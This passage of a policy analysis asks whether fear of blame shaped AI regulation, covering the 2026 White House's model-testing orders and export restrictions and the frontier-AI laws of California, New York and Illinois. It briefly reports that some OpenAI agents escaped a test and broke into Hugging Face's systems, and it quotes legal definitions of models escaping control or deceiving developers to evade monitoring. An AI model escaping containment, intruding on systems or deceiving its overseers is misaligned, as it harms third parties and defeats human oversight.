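The history of air travel is also the best argument for paying close attention to single disasters. In 1986 an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, and Congress then required airliners to carry systems that warn pilots of an impending collision and tell them how to avoid it. Once airlines had fitted these systems, no American airliner had a fatal mid-air collision until the one in Washington, which happened at about 300 feet, too low for the system to tell the pilots to climb or descend. In the late 1990s regulators and airlines set out to cut the risk of dying on an American airline by 80% in ten years, and they reported a cut of 83%.

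A system that responded only to blame would probably not have done so well. In July 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing 230 people, and many suspected a bomb. President Bill Clinton, who faced re-election in November, announced new security measures and set up the commission that also recommended child seats. It proposed ambitious changes to airport security after only 45 days. The NTSB investigated for four years and concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had exploded, probably because of an electrical fault. The FAA later required airlines to make the vapour in such tanks less likely to ignite. Tighter airport security would not have prevented the explosion, but the change to the tanks might have.

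Several conditions made this kind of learning possible. The NTSB has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975 and makes no rules, so it has none of its own to defend. American law keeps its conclusions about the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages, which gives airlines and manufacturers less reason to hide evidence. Flight recorders and wreckage usually let investigators work out what happened. Because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical planes, one fix can remove a fault from all of them. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential NASA programme and generally escape a penalty if the mistake was not deliberate. Much of the later improvement came from studying incidents in which nobody died.

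The FAA's power to refuse the NTSB's recommendations also matters. The NTSB focuses on the people who die in crashes and doesn't have to weigh the cost of what it recommends, so following all its recommendations would have meant adopting the child-seat rule. The FAA considers costs and side effects, but it can be slow to admit that a plane or helicopter route it approved is dangerous. Flying became safer when investigators found the cause of a crash and the regulator compared possible remedies. After the Colgan crash, Congress overrode both agencies by setting its own minimum number of flight hours for pilots.

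Aviation could learn from its accidents partly because each crash killed at most a few hundred people and left investigators able to prevent the next one. To learn about AI in the same way, a regulator would need the early accidents to be small.

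## Why did the White House change course on AI in 2026?

In the spring of 2026 the White House began to plan government tests of frontier models, although no AI system had yet caused a disaster. A year earlier it had treated such tests as a burden on American companies. President Trump and his staff made most of the decisions, so the episode is the most direct evidence so far on whether an elected executive regulates AI to avoid blame. But most accounts of the internal arguments come from unnamed sources, some of whom may have wanted to influence the result.

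### Hands off in 2025

On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. It had required companies to share safety test results with the government before releasing AI systems that posed a risk to national security, the economy or public health (Shepardson, Alper and Shah, 2026, *White House considers government reviews for AI models, NYT reports*). A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. In July 2025 Trump published a plan to remove rules that slowed AI, and in December he signed an order against differing state AI laws. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a later order lists both as achievements. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, championed this policy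 as the White House's AI and crypto "czar" until he left the post in March 2026.

Fear of blame does not explain these decisions well. A president who worried about being held responsible for an AI disaster would have left Biden's order alone or quietly stopped enforcing it. Trump revoked it on his first day, which gave his opponents a specific act to blame if an untested model ever did great damage.

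### Mythos

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company declined to release it to the public. A hospital or bank can use such a model to find and fix flaws in its own systems, but a criminal can use it to find them first. Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access so they could start fixing flaws.

The announcement came during a feud between the Department of Defense and Anthropic. In February the department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not drop contract terms that limited the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). On 17 April Susie Wiles, the White House chief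 of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an unnamed Trump adviser who said that everyone had been complaining and that the matter had gone up to Wiles so that she could "hear Dario out", which suggests that she stepped in to settle the dispute.

On 4 May the *New York Times* reported that the administration was considering an order on reviewing new models before their release. Officials wanted to avoid political fallout from a devastating cyberattack carried out with AI, according to AFP's summary of the report, *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). This is the most direct evidence of blame avoidance in the episode, but the officials are unnamed, the phrase about political fallout is a journalist's paraphrase, and nobody attributed the worry to Trump. The report also gave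 another motive, which was to see whether the models could be useful to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A White House official dismissed talk of an order as speculation.

The *Times* also described growing public anxiety about AI's effects on jobs, energy bills, education and mental health. Most of these harms are diffuse, but the order officials were drafting dealt with cyberattacks. That looks like a preference for the vivid danger, although the White House had not ignored the others. In March it had asked Congress to pass laws to protect children and shield communities from high energy costs, leaving those problems to legislators while it dealt with cyberattacks itself.

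The White House's cyber office was working on a scheme for the Pentagon to test models before government bodies used them. One of two unnamed sources for Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* said this work was under way before Mythos appeared. If so, alarm over Mythos sped up a change that security officials already wanted. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. Its testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was already doing voluntary testing with the leading companies.

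### The order Trump did not sign

On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order the next afternoon. About three hours before the ceremony, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington, it called the event off. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, described what a leaked draft of the order contained:

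- *A threshold.* The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic spying and code-breaking, would lead secret tests to decide which models were powerful enough to count.
- *Early access.* A company with such a model could let the government and "trusted partners" examine it before release, for up to 90 days.
- *Repairs.* The Treasury would run a clearinghouse in which companies and operators of critical infrastructure could find and fix software flaws together.
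- *A disclaimer.* Nothing in the section on testing would authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

Trump told reporters he was postponing signing the AI executive order because the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*, 2026). Unnamed sources gave other reasons. Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One source told Axios that the president "just hates regulation". Three people told the *Washington Post* that the executives had warned him the vetting system could hold back a technology at the centre of the economy, according to a summary in Threat Beat's *Cyber Briefing*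 (2026).

*AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026) sets out two arguments that Sacks reportedly made to Trump. The first was that the order would add little because companies were already letting the government test their models. The second was that it might slow American companies while their lead over China was narrow. These arguments are in tension, because an order that added little would not have slowed anyone much. Sacks's supporters would reply that a voluntary review could become compulsory.

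The industry was divided. A person told Semafor that OpenAI supported the order. Semafor also reported that Musk and others had found allies at the National Economic Council and among Vance's staff. Bessent wanted the order, and nobody warned him that Trump was about to drop it. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that he had already complained in private that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was too slow to protect banks and infrastructure. It cites two senior officials and two other people, all unnamed.

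It is hard to explain Trump's refusal to sign the order if his main fear was blame for a cyberattack. The order was voluntary and undemanding, and signing it beside the heads of the companies would have given him a record of action. Days earlier, his former chief strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in his own movement had urged him to go further and make tests compulsory. Instead he publicly cancelled the ceremony himself, which opponents would have used against him after an attack.

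Weaver's theory can be used to defend the blame explanation, but the result just redescribes lobbying and doesn't support the claim that fear of a catastrophe drives the rules. In the theory, politicians fear concentrated losses most. Here the certain losses would have fallen on a few rich companies that could phone the president, while the public's loss was only a possibility. On this reading, Trump was avoiding blame from executives in May rather than from voters after some later catastrophe.

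Frazier and Rozenshtein argued that opponents of the order had chosen to panic later rather than deliberate now. If a model began to find and exploit unknown software flaws at scale, the government would have no settled process for responding and would improvise under enormous political pressure. The blame calculation produces the same pattern of neglect and haste, although neither of them attributed the neglect to fear of blame.

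### A weaker order and a stricter act

Trump signed a new version twelve days after he cancelled the ceremony. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation". It keeps the voluntary tests and the clearinghouse but cuts the review from 90 days to 30. Politico called this the industry's latest victory, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The Brennan Center noted that Sacks dropped his opposition once the review was shorter.

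The order does not settle what happens when testers find something alarming. A company can release its model anyway, since the tests are voluntary, or the 30 days may run out before the testers finish. The Brennan Center pointed out that the agency with the most relevant experience, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had lost a third of its staff under Trump, and that he had proposed to cut its budget by another $700 million. An administration chiefly worried about a cyberattack would have strengthened that agency. But budget cuts that began before Mythos may only show that the people who write budgets did not yet share the new worry.

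A voluntary test is also an odd choice for anyone trying to avoid blame, because it gives the government knowledge of a danger without the power to stop it. Suppose a test cuts the yearly chance of an attack by a quarter, from 1% to 0.75%. As in the example of the governor's licence, the test lowers the president's expected blame only if his share of the blame rises by less than a third, say from 0.2 to under 0.27. His share could easily rise by more than that once people learned that federal testers had examined the model and had not stopped its release.

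Within two weeks the administration took a much stricter step. On 12 or 13 June (accounts differ), the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos 5 and the public version, Fable 5. The department used its export powers rather than the new order, whose tests did not yet exist. Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* recounts that Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

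According to Ferren, the reported reasons were that outsiders had gained access to restricted models and that users could sometimes get around the safeguards in public ones. The Brennan Center wrote that the department had apparently acted on a tip from another company. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic to Bessent, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed to release it in stages. By the end of the month Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had let Mythos return for limited use. In his letter, he credited "significant progress" in Anthropic's work with the government, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

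These restrictions harmed security. The administration had planned to let defenders use the new models to repair software before adversaries had anything as good. Ferren estimated that China's best models were only three to eight months behind, so each week without Mythos left defenders less time. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. Sacks publicly warned that the White House was departing from its own strategy "at our peril".

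The sudden ban looks more like a product of fear of blame than anything Trump did in May. Officials had learned of a specific weakness, and if an attacker had used it, the record would have shown that they knew. But an official who cared only about harm might also have shut the models off for a few days to find out how bad the weakness was. Some people suspected that the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic motivated the ban, but the administration's allies denied this. Fortune (2026) reported that unnamed senior officials portrayed Amodei as arrogant and hard to reach during the dispute, and that Anthropic contested their account. The White House's request to OpenAI, which had no such feud, suggests that the feud was not the whole explanation.

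### Secret tests

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary tests. On 3 August a White House official said that they had met the deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing the next day, Semafor reported. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported, citing three unnamed sources, that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News.

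Officials had already told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while they put the order into effect, according to unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Security justifies some of this secrecy but not all of it, since a published test of hacking ability could guide hackers. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually opposes regulation, complained that outsiders would not know which companies the framework covered, what criteria testers would use or who the "trusted partners" with early access were. A company left out of the briefings could not easily decide whether to take part.

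Secrecy also protects officials from criticism. If the criteria are unpublished, nobody can show after an attack that the White House ignored them. In Hinterleitner and Sager's terms, this lowers the chance that a mistake becomes a scandal, though the concealment would make any scandal worse. Weaver's blame avoiders limit their own discretion so that nobody can hold a choice against them, whereas a secret framework lets officials decide each case as they like. That suits officials who want influence over the companies, or who want to see the models first, better than it suits blame avoiders.

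Semafor's technology column defended the secrecy on roughly those grounds. It argued that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the tests were useful mainly for giving the government a "head start" on what was coming, including new ways to attack and defend. A government would want to keep that information private.

In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The White House kept to the timetable it had set in June, and the framework remained voluntary. The incident had a named company and a named victim, but it did not produce the haste that the theory predicts, perhaps because nobody was hurt and the public could blame OpenAI.

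### Trump calls it a hoax

In mid-August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Trump had neither explained his objectives for AI nor voiced recent concerns about it, although he planned to raise the subject with China's president, Xi Jinping. On 14 September, after Amodei had called on companies to slow down and a former researcher had accused them of gambling with people's lives, Trump wrote on his social media site that AI "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

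This is close to the opposite of blame avoidance. By naming himself as the safeguard, Trump claimed control of an outcome, and the experiments Chipman describes suggest that voters judge leaders more harshly if they seemed to be in control. He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous" regulatory and criminal power over AI companies, which would make it harder for him to argue after a disaster that he had lacked the authority to act. He wrote the posts seven weeks before the midterm elections, when a president worried about voters and AI had the most reason to sound careful.

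Trump may have felt safe from blame. If he believed the danger was a hoax, he would have expected no catastrophe and so no blame for one. He also cannot run for president again, so any punishment from voters would fall on his party. And supporters who share his view might blame the companies or the Democrats for an attack. These possibilities would explain why he did not fear blame, but they do not show that avoiding blame was the reason for what he did.

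His administration remained divided. Wiles and Bessent were open to regulation, while Lutnick wanted Washington not to interfere, according to a report in *The Atlantic* that Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) summarises. Vance publicly questioned why the companies suddenly wanted the government to rein them in.

The two sides of the administration's policy appeared together at a White House summit on 29 September. Trump signed an order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as the start of an era. Technology executives signed a separate accord, a voluntary framework for regulating themselves (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating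 them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The accord leaves responsibility with the companies, which would suit a president who wanted someone else to answer for a failure. But it also suits a president who dislikes regulation and enjoys ceremonies. Trump was claiming credit for AI as a whole, which ties him to it more closely than a cautious politician would like.

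### Bessent and the liability shield

A week after Trump's posts, Bessent told CNBC that the government would not take over responsibility for AI from the companies. Pringle (2026) quotes him in *Scott Bessent*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%. Bessent accused the laboratories of warning of such a chance and then asking for a "liability shield", meaning protection from being held responsible for harm they caused. He called this "good business for them, bad business for the American people". He said OpenAI's management was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, and that the laboratories "can slow down any time they want to."

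His stated reason is respectable. A company that must pay for the damage it causes has an incentive to prevent it, and a shield would remove that incentive. Suppose a company could earn an extra $300 million by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the company would wait if it had to pay in full, but go ahead if the government had agreed to pay instead.

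The argument weakens as the disaster grows. If the same company could pay only $20 billion before it went bankrupt, its expected cost would be $200 million, and it would release the model early even without a shield. In the case Bessent chose, an event that might end humanity, nobody would be left to sue. For harms of that size, a government needs a way to stop a release beforehand. It can have that and still leave companies liable, just as American law requires cars to meet safety standards and still lets people sue their makers. So refusing a shield is not a reason to reject rules, although Bessent came close to treating it as one when he said companies could slow down any time they liked.

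His account of what the companies wanted is also open to question. Pringle reports that Amodei's essay asked the government to help coordinate safety standards around the world and make them legally binding, which would add to the companies' obligations. A company that could show it had complied with a binding standard might later be helped by that in court, but asking for such a standard is much less than asking the government to accept the blame.

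Bessent's words fit an attempt to avoid blame, but his behaviour over the year suggests otherwise. He said the companies would be responsible for a future disaster and were responsible for a past one. Hood would class this shift of responsibility as an agency strategy, and because Bessent said it on television, it does not depend on an unnamed source. But he had also pushed for the tests, sought a leading role for his own department and reportedly complained that a colleague was too slow. An official who mainly wanted to stay out of trouble would have left AI to the cyber director, whose job it was.

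Bessent most likely took the danger seriously and also saw a political risk in seeming to guarantee the companies' safety. But he is an appointee, so the interview is weak evidence about the president, who had just told the public that he himself was the guardrail.

### After the midterms

On 8 November, five days after the midterm elections, the Associated Press reported that staff at CAISI, the federal testing centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, and the arrangement raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in keeping with Trump's order.

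A president who wanted to avoid blame would keep the testers at a distance, so that he could blame them if they missed a danger. Bringing them closer makes it harder to shift the blame, though the informality might still help him by leaving no formal line of responsibility to trace. The White House may also have wanted to see the test results early, or to control what the centre said about favoured companies. The report's sources were unnamed, and it does not settle which motive was behind the change.

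### Who wanted what

The White House had no single aim on AI, because the people in it disagreed. Hegseth, the defense secretary, belonged to a group that wanted greater barriers around models like Mythos because it feared China would get hold of them, according to Raw Story's *West Wing hit by 3-way schism*. An unnamed official told The Daily Beast that Cairncross was caught between pleasing the industry and protecting the government.

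| Person | What the person reportedly wanted | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, president | No rule that would slow American companies | His own statements |
| Wiles, chief of staff | Little regulation, but an early look at new models | Unnamed sources; in public she said only that the government would not pick winners |
| Bessent, treasury secretary | Faster protection for banks and infrastructure, with companies still liable | Unnamed sources on the first, his own interview on the second |
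| Vance, vice president | Cooperation with companies instead of regulation | His own speeches; unnamed sources on his staff's opposition to the May order |
| Sacks, adviser until March | As few limits as possible, to stay ahead of China | His own posts; unnamed sources on his call to Trump |
| Lutnick, commerce secretary | A government that stays out of the way | A summary of a magazine report; his own department restricted Anthropic |
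| Hegseth, defense secretary | Stronger barriers around the most capable models | Unnamed officials |

Wiles's motives matter most for the blame explanation. She is a political strategist who had seldom dealt with AI, and protecting the president's standing is part of her job. Axios reported that she became involved because she was receptive to Bessent's fears for the financial system. A banking crisis caused by an AI model would be a political disaster, but no named source has said she thought of it that way. In her one public statement on the subject that spring, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026), she reassured companies.

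### Five explanations

Blame avoidance is one of five explanations for what the White House did. The others are sincere concern for security, competition with China, industry lobbying, and the wish to see powerful models early. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each explanation would have led someone to expect each step.

| Step | Blame | Security | China | Lobbying | Early access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
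| Revoking Biden's order, January 2025 | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Planning tests, April and May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cancelling the order, 21 May | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signing a weaker order, 2 June | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Restricting new models, June | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Keeping the tests secret, August | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
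| "Hoax" posts and voluntary accord, September | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Refusing a liability shield, September | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Supervising the testing centre, November | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Partly |

Concern for security best explains the change of direction in April. Mythos provided real new information about what attackers would soon be able to do, and an official who cared only about expected harm would have responded to it. But concern for security doesn't explain the president's own decisions, such as the cancelled ceremony, the "hoax" posts and the cuts to the cybersecurity agency.

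Trump himself gave China as the reason, and this matches what he had said and done since 2025. But the explanation is nearly as flexible as blame avoidance. Sacks thought competition with China required fast releases and Hegseth thought it required barriers, so almost any decision could count as a response to China. The June limits on foreign users, for example, kept the models from Chinese users but also from allies, whom the administration hoped to persuade to buy American AI.

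The strongest evidence for lobbying is its timing. The order was dropped within hours of the calls from Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg, and it returned with the review cut to a third of its length. The accounts of those calls are anonymous, but several news organisations gathered them separately and they agree. Lobbying cannot explain why officials wanted tests in the first place, why they restricted the products of two of the country's leading AI companies in June, or why Trump revived the order.

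The wish for early access fits the design of the tests very well. The NSA sets the threshold, the government sees the models first but cannot block them, and the public learns nothing. The government already wanted access to AI systems. In May the Department of Defense had agreed with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on military uses of AI. But those agreements also show that the government could get much of this access by contract, and the Pentagon had spent the spring trying to cut itself off from the company with the most striking model.

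The evidence for the remaining explanation, blame avoidance, is one anonymous sentence about political fallout, an interview the treasury secretary gave, and a sudden ban in June that several motives could explain. Blame avoidance does not explain the decisions in May and September, which Trump plainly made himself and for which the evidence is on the record. If fear of being blamed for an AI catastrophe shaped federal policy in 2026, it did so mostly through his staff, who could draft an order but not make him sign it.

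## Which AI harms have governors and legislatures acted on?

State records show more clearly than presidential orders which AI harms elected executives have acted on and what they refused to do. A president can cancel an order hours before signing it and keep the details of the next one secret, but a governor receives a bill with exact wording from the legislature and has to sign it, veto it or bargain for changes.

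### One definition in three states

Three states have passed laws aimed at AI catastrophes. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it in 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026.

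The main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Each company must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. No official has to approve a model before release.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must do one of these things:

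- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something in the same way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- escape the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature first passed a higher threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published in January, copies California's definition, including the single-incident clause. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same clause, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the definition Pritzker signed virtually identical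 to California's and New York's.

| | California | New York, as amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Property damage | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Only harm from a single incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
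| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

### What the clause leaves out

Some invented cases show how the definition works:

| Harm in one year | Size | Single incident? | One of the listed ways? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nerve gas attack, planned with a model's expert-level help | 60 deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ten such attacks by unconnected groups | 100 deaths | No | Yes | No |
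| A model robs 2,000 small firms on its own, one at a time | $1.2 billion | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Hackers use a model to sabotage a water plant, directing each step | 500 deaths | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Bad medical advice from chatbots | 200 deaths | No | No | No |

The ten small gas attacks would kill more people than the large one, but the definition leaves them out. This may matter little in practice, because safeguards that stop a model from helping with one attack would also stop it from helping with ten. The clause matters more for theft and fraud, where many small losses can add up to billions. None of the laws defines an incident, so a court might treat a linked series of thefts as a single incident.

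Even without the clause, these laws would not cover the chatbot deaths, because bad advice is not on the list either. The list therefore does more than the clause to keep diffuse harm out of these laws.

The water plant is the hardest case for the blame explanation. An attack that killed 500 people would be a political disaster for a governor whether or not a human had directed the model, so a legislature trying to avoid blame for a vivid catastrophe would have covered it.

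### Why the drafters wrote it this way

An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered the water plant. According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill's list in July 2025 included helping with a cyberattack. The bill also counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", so 2,000 robberies by one criminal group would probably have counted together. The threshold was higher then, at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

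By September legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). They tightened several definitions, dropped a requirement for independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee gave no separate reason for cutting "scheme, or course of conduct", but the most likely one is that companies wanted a narrower law. Industry pressure does not explain every change, since lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 broadened the bill.

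Experts advising the state had recommended that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. The committee justified the list by arguing that each item would once have required an expert. Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for choosing what to regulate, and it doesn't depend on how many people die at once.

The single-incident clause also has a practical defence. Americans reported $16.6 billion in internet crime losses to the FBI in 2024. If losses from unconnected crimes were added together, ordinary fraud committed with a popular model could soon pass the $1 billion threshold, and companies would have to treat it as they treat a biological attack.

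State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* that the bill was never meant to cover every risk from AI. Other bills, he said, dealt with discrimination, job losses, deepfakes and scams. He had become interested in catastrophes through startup founders and AI engineers in San Francisco, which suggests the subject reached the legislature through specialists rather than frightened voters.

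Thresholds like these also exist where leaders do not face competitive elections. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, note that SB 53's definition is consistent with the most severe tier in China's plan for natural disaster relief. Emergency planners commonly sort disasters by size, and California and Illinois have their emergency agencies receive incident reports. The definition may therefore come more from emergency planning practice than from politicians' fear of blame.

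The rules on reporting are harder to defend as a way to reduce harm. The July version of the bill required companies to report any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The final law requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury, so a company would not have to report under this rule that a criminal gang had stolen a dangerous model's weights but not yet used them. Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied incidents in which nobody died, and legislators gave up some of this kind of information about AI to satisfy the bill's opponents. The law requires a report even if nobody is hurt in one case, when a model deceives the company to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

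### Newsom's veto and his signature

A year before he signed SB 53, Newsom vetoed a much stricter bill by the same author. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take safety precautions before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and created a state board to oversee the rules. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and 30% for later offences, so even a first fine could have been about ten times the maximum under SB 53.

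The state Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and the fight that followed set AI safety experts against prominent venture capitalists, according to Fortune (2024). The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the bill would also have let the attorney general hold developers liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

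Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave these reasons:

- *Size is a poor guide to danger.* The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. It could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".
- *Use matters.* The bill ignored whether a company used a model in a risky setting or for important decisions, and imposed strict standards on even basic functions.
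- *The evidence was thin.* Rules should rest on an empirical study of what AI systems can do and how they are changing.

He also wrote that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom's veto message was a poor way to avoid blame. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", and then rejected the bill meant to prevent one. After an attack, opponents would quote that sentence against him. He also wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI in the previous 30 days, so he had chosen to act on present harms rather than a future catastrophe.

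Blame avoidance can still explain the veto. A state board would have made Newsom's administration share the blame for every model the board oversaw, much as the licence did for the governor in the earlier example. Under SB 53, the company writes the plan and answers for breaking it, so the state bears less of the responsibility. When Newsom worried about a false sense of security, he may also have worried that people would blame the state for reassuring them.

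Newsom's stated objections to SB 1047 also apply to SB 53, so they don't explain well why he treated the two bills differently. SB 53 uses the same measure of computing power and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues, so it also targets the biggest models. Like SB 1047, it ignores the setting in which a company uses a model. Newsom could reply that people expect less protection from a law that only requires disclosure, so it misleads them less.

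His third reason is more convincing. After the veto he asked a group of experts to study the subject, and SB 53 drew on their June 2025 report. But legislators had added the audits to carry out one of the experts' recommendations, then removed them to satisfy opponents. A governor guided mainly by the experts would have wanted the audits back. The simplest explanation is that Newsom wanted a law the industry could tolerate. Anthropic, one of the companies SB 53 would regulate, supported it.

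### Hochul and Pritzker

Hochul had more control over the wording than Newsom, because New York governors often agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to change it in the next session. She reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless the legislature agreed to replace its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, settled on a version that took most of its text from California's law.

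The amendments to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created a dedicated office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by developer fees.

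Copying California's law resembles Weaver's strategy of jumping on the bandwagon, because Hochul could say that California had done the same if the law failed. But a governor worried only about blame would have avoided the new office, because it is a part of her administration that people can accuse of missing a danger. Companies also had good reason to want the same rules in both states, and the lower penalties benefited them directly. Hochul could claim credit for the signing before the November 2026 election, while companies faced no enforcement until after it, which suits a politician who wants credit from voters without a fight with the industry.

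Governor Pritzker of Illinois signed the strictest of the three laws. It requires an independent auditor to check every year whether a company has followed its own plan, but not whether its models are safe. The Daily Herald reports that Pritzker used the signing to accuse Congress and the president of failing to act because many of them were "captive to special interests". He could repeat the accusation after a disaster, so the speech fits blame avoidance. It also fits ordinary party politics, since Pritzker is a Democrat criticising a Republican president.

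The law's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Pritzker signed it three months after Anthropic announced Mythos, so new evidence of danger may have helped. But its definition of catastrophe came almost word for word from a law California had passed before Mythos existed.

All three governors signed before any AI disaster had happened. This is weak evidence against the prediction that executives neglect a danger until something visible happens. Only strict and costly rules would have clearly contradicted it, and these laws mostly require large companies to publish and follow the kind of plans the leading ones already had.

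### Teenagers and companion chatbots

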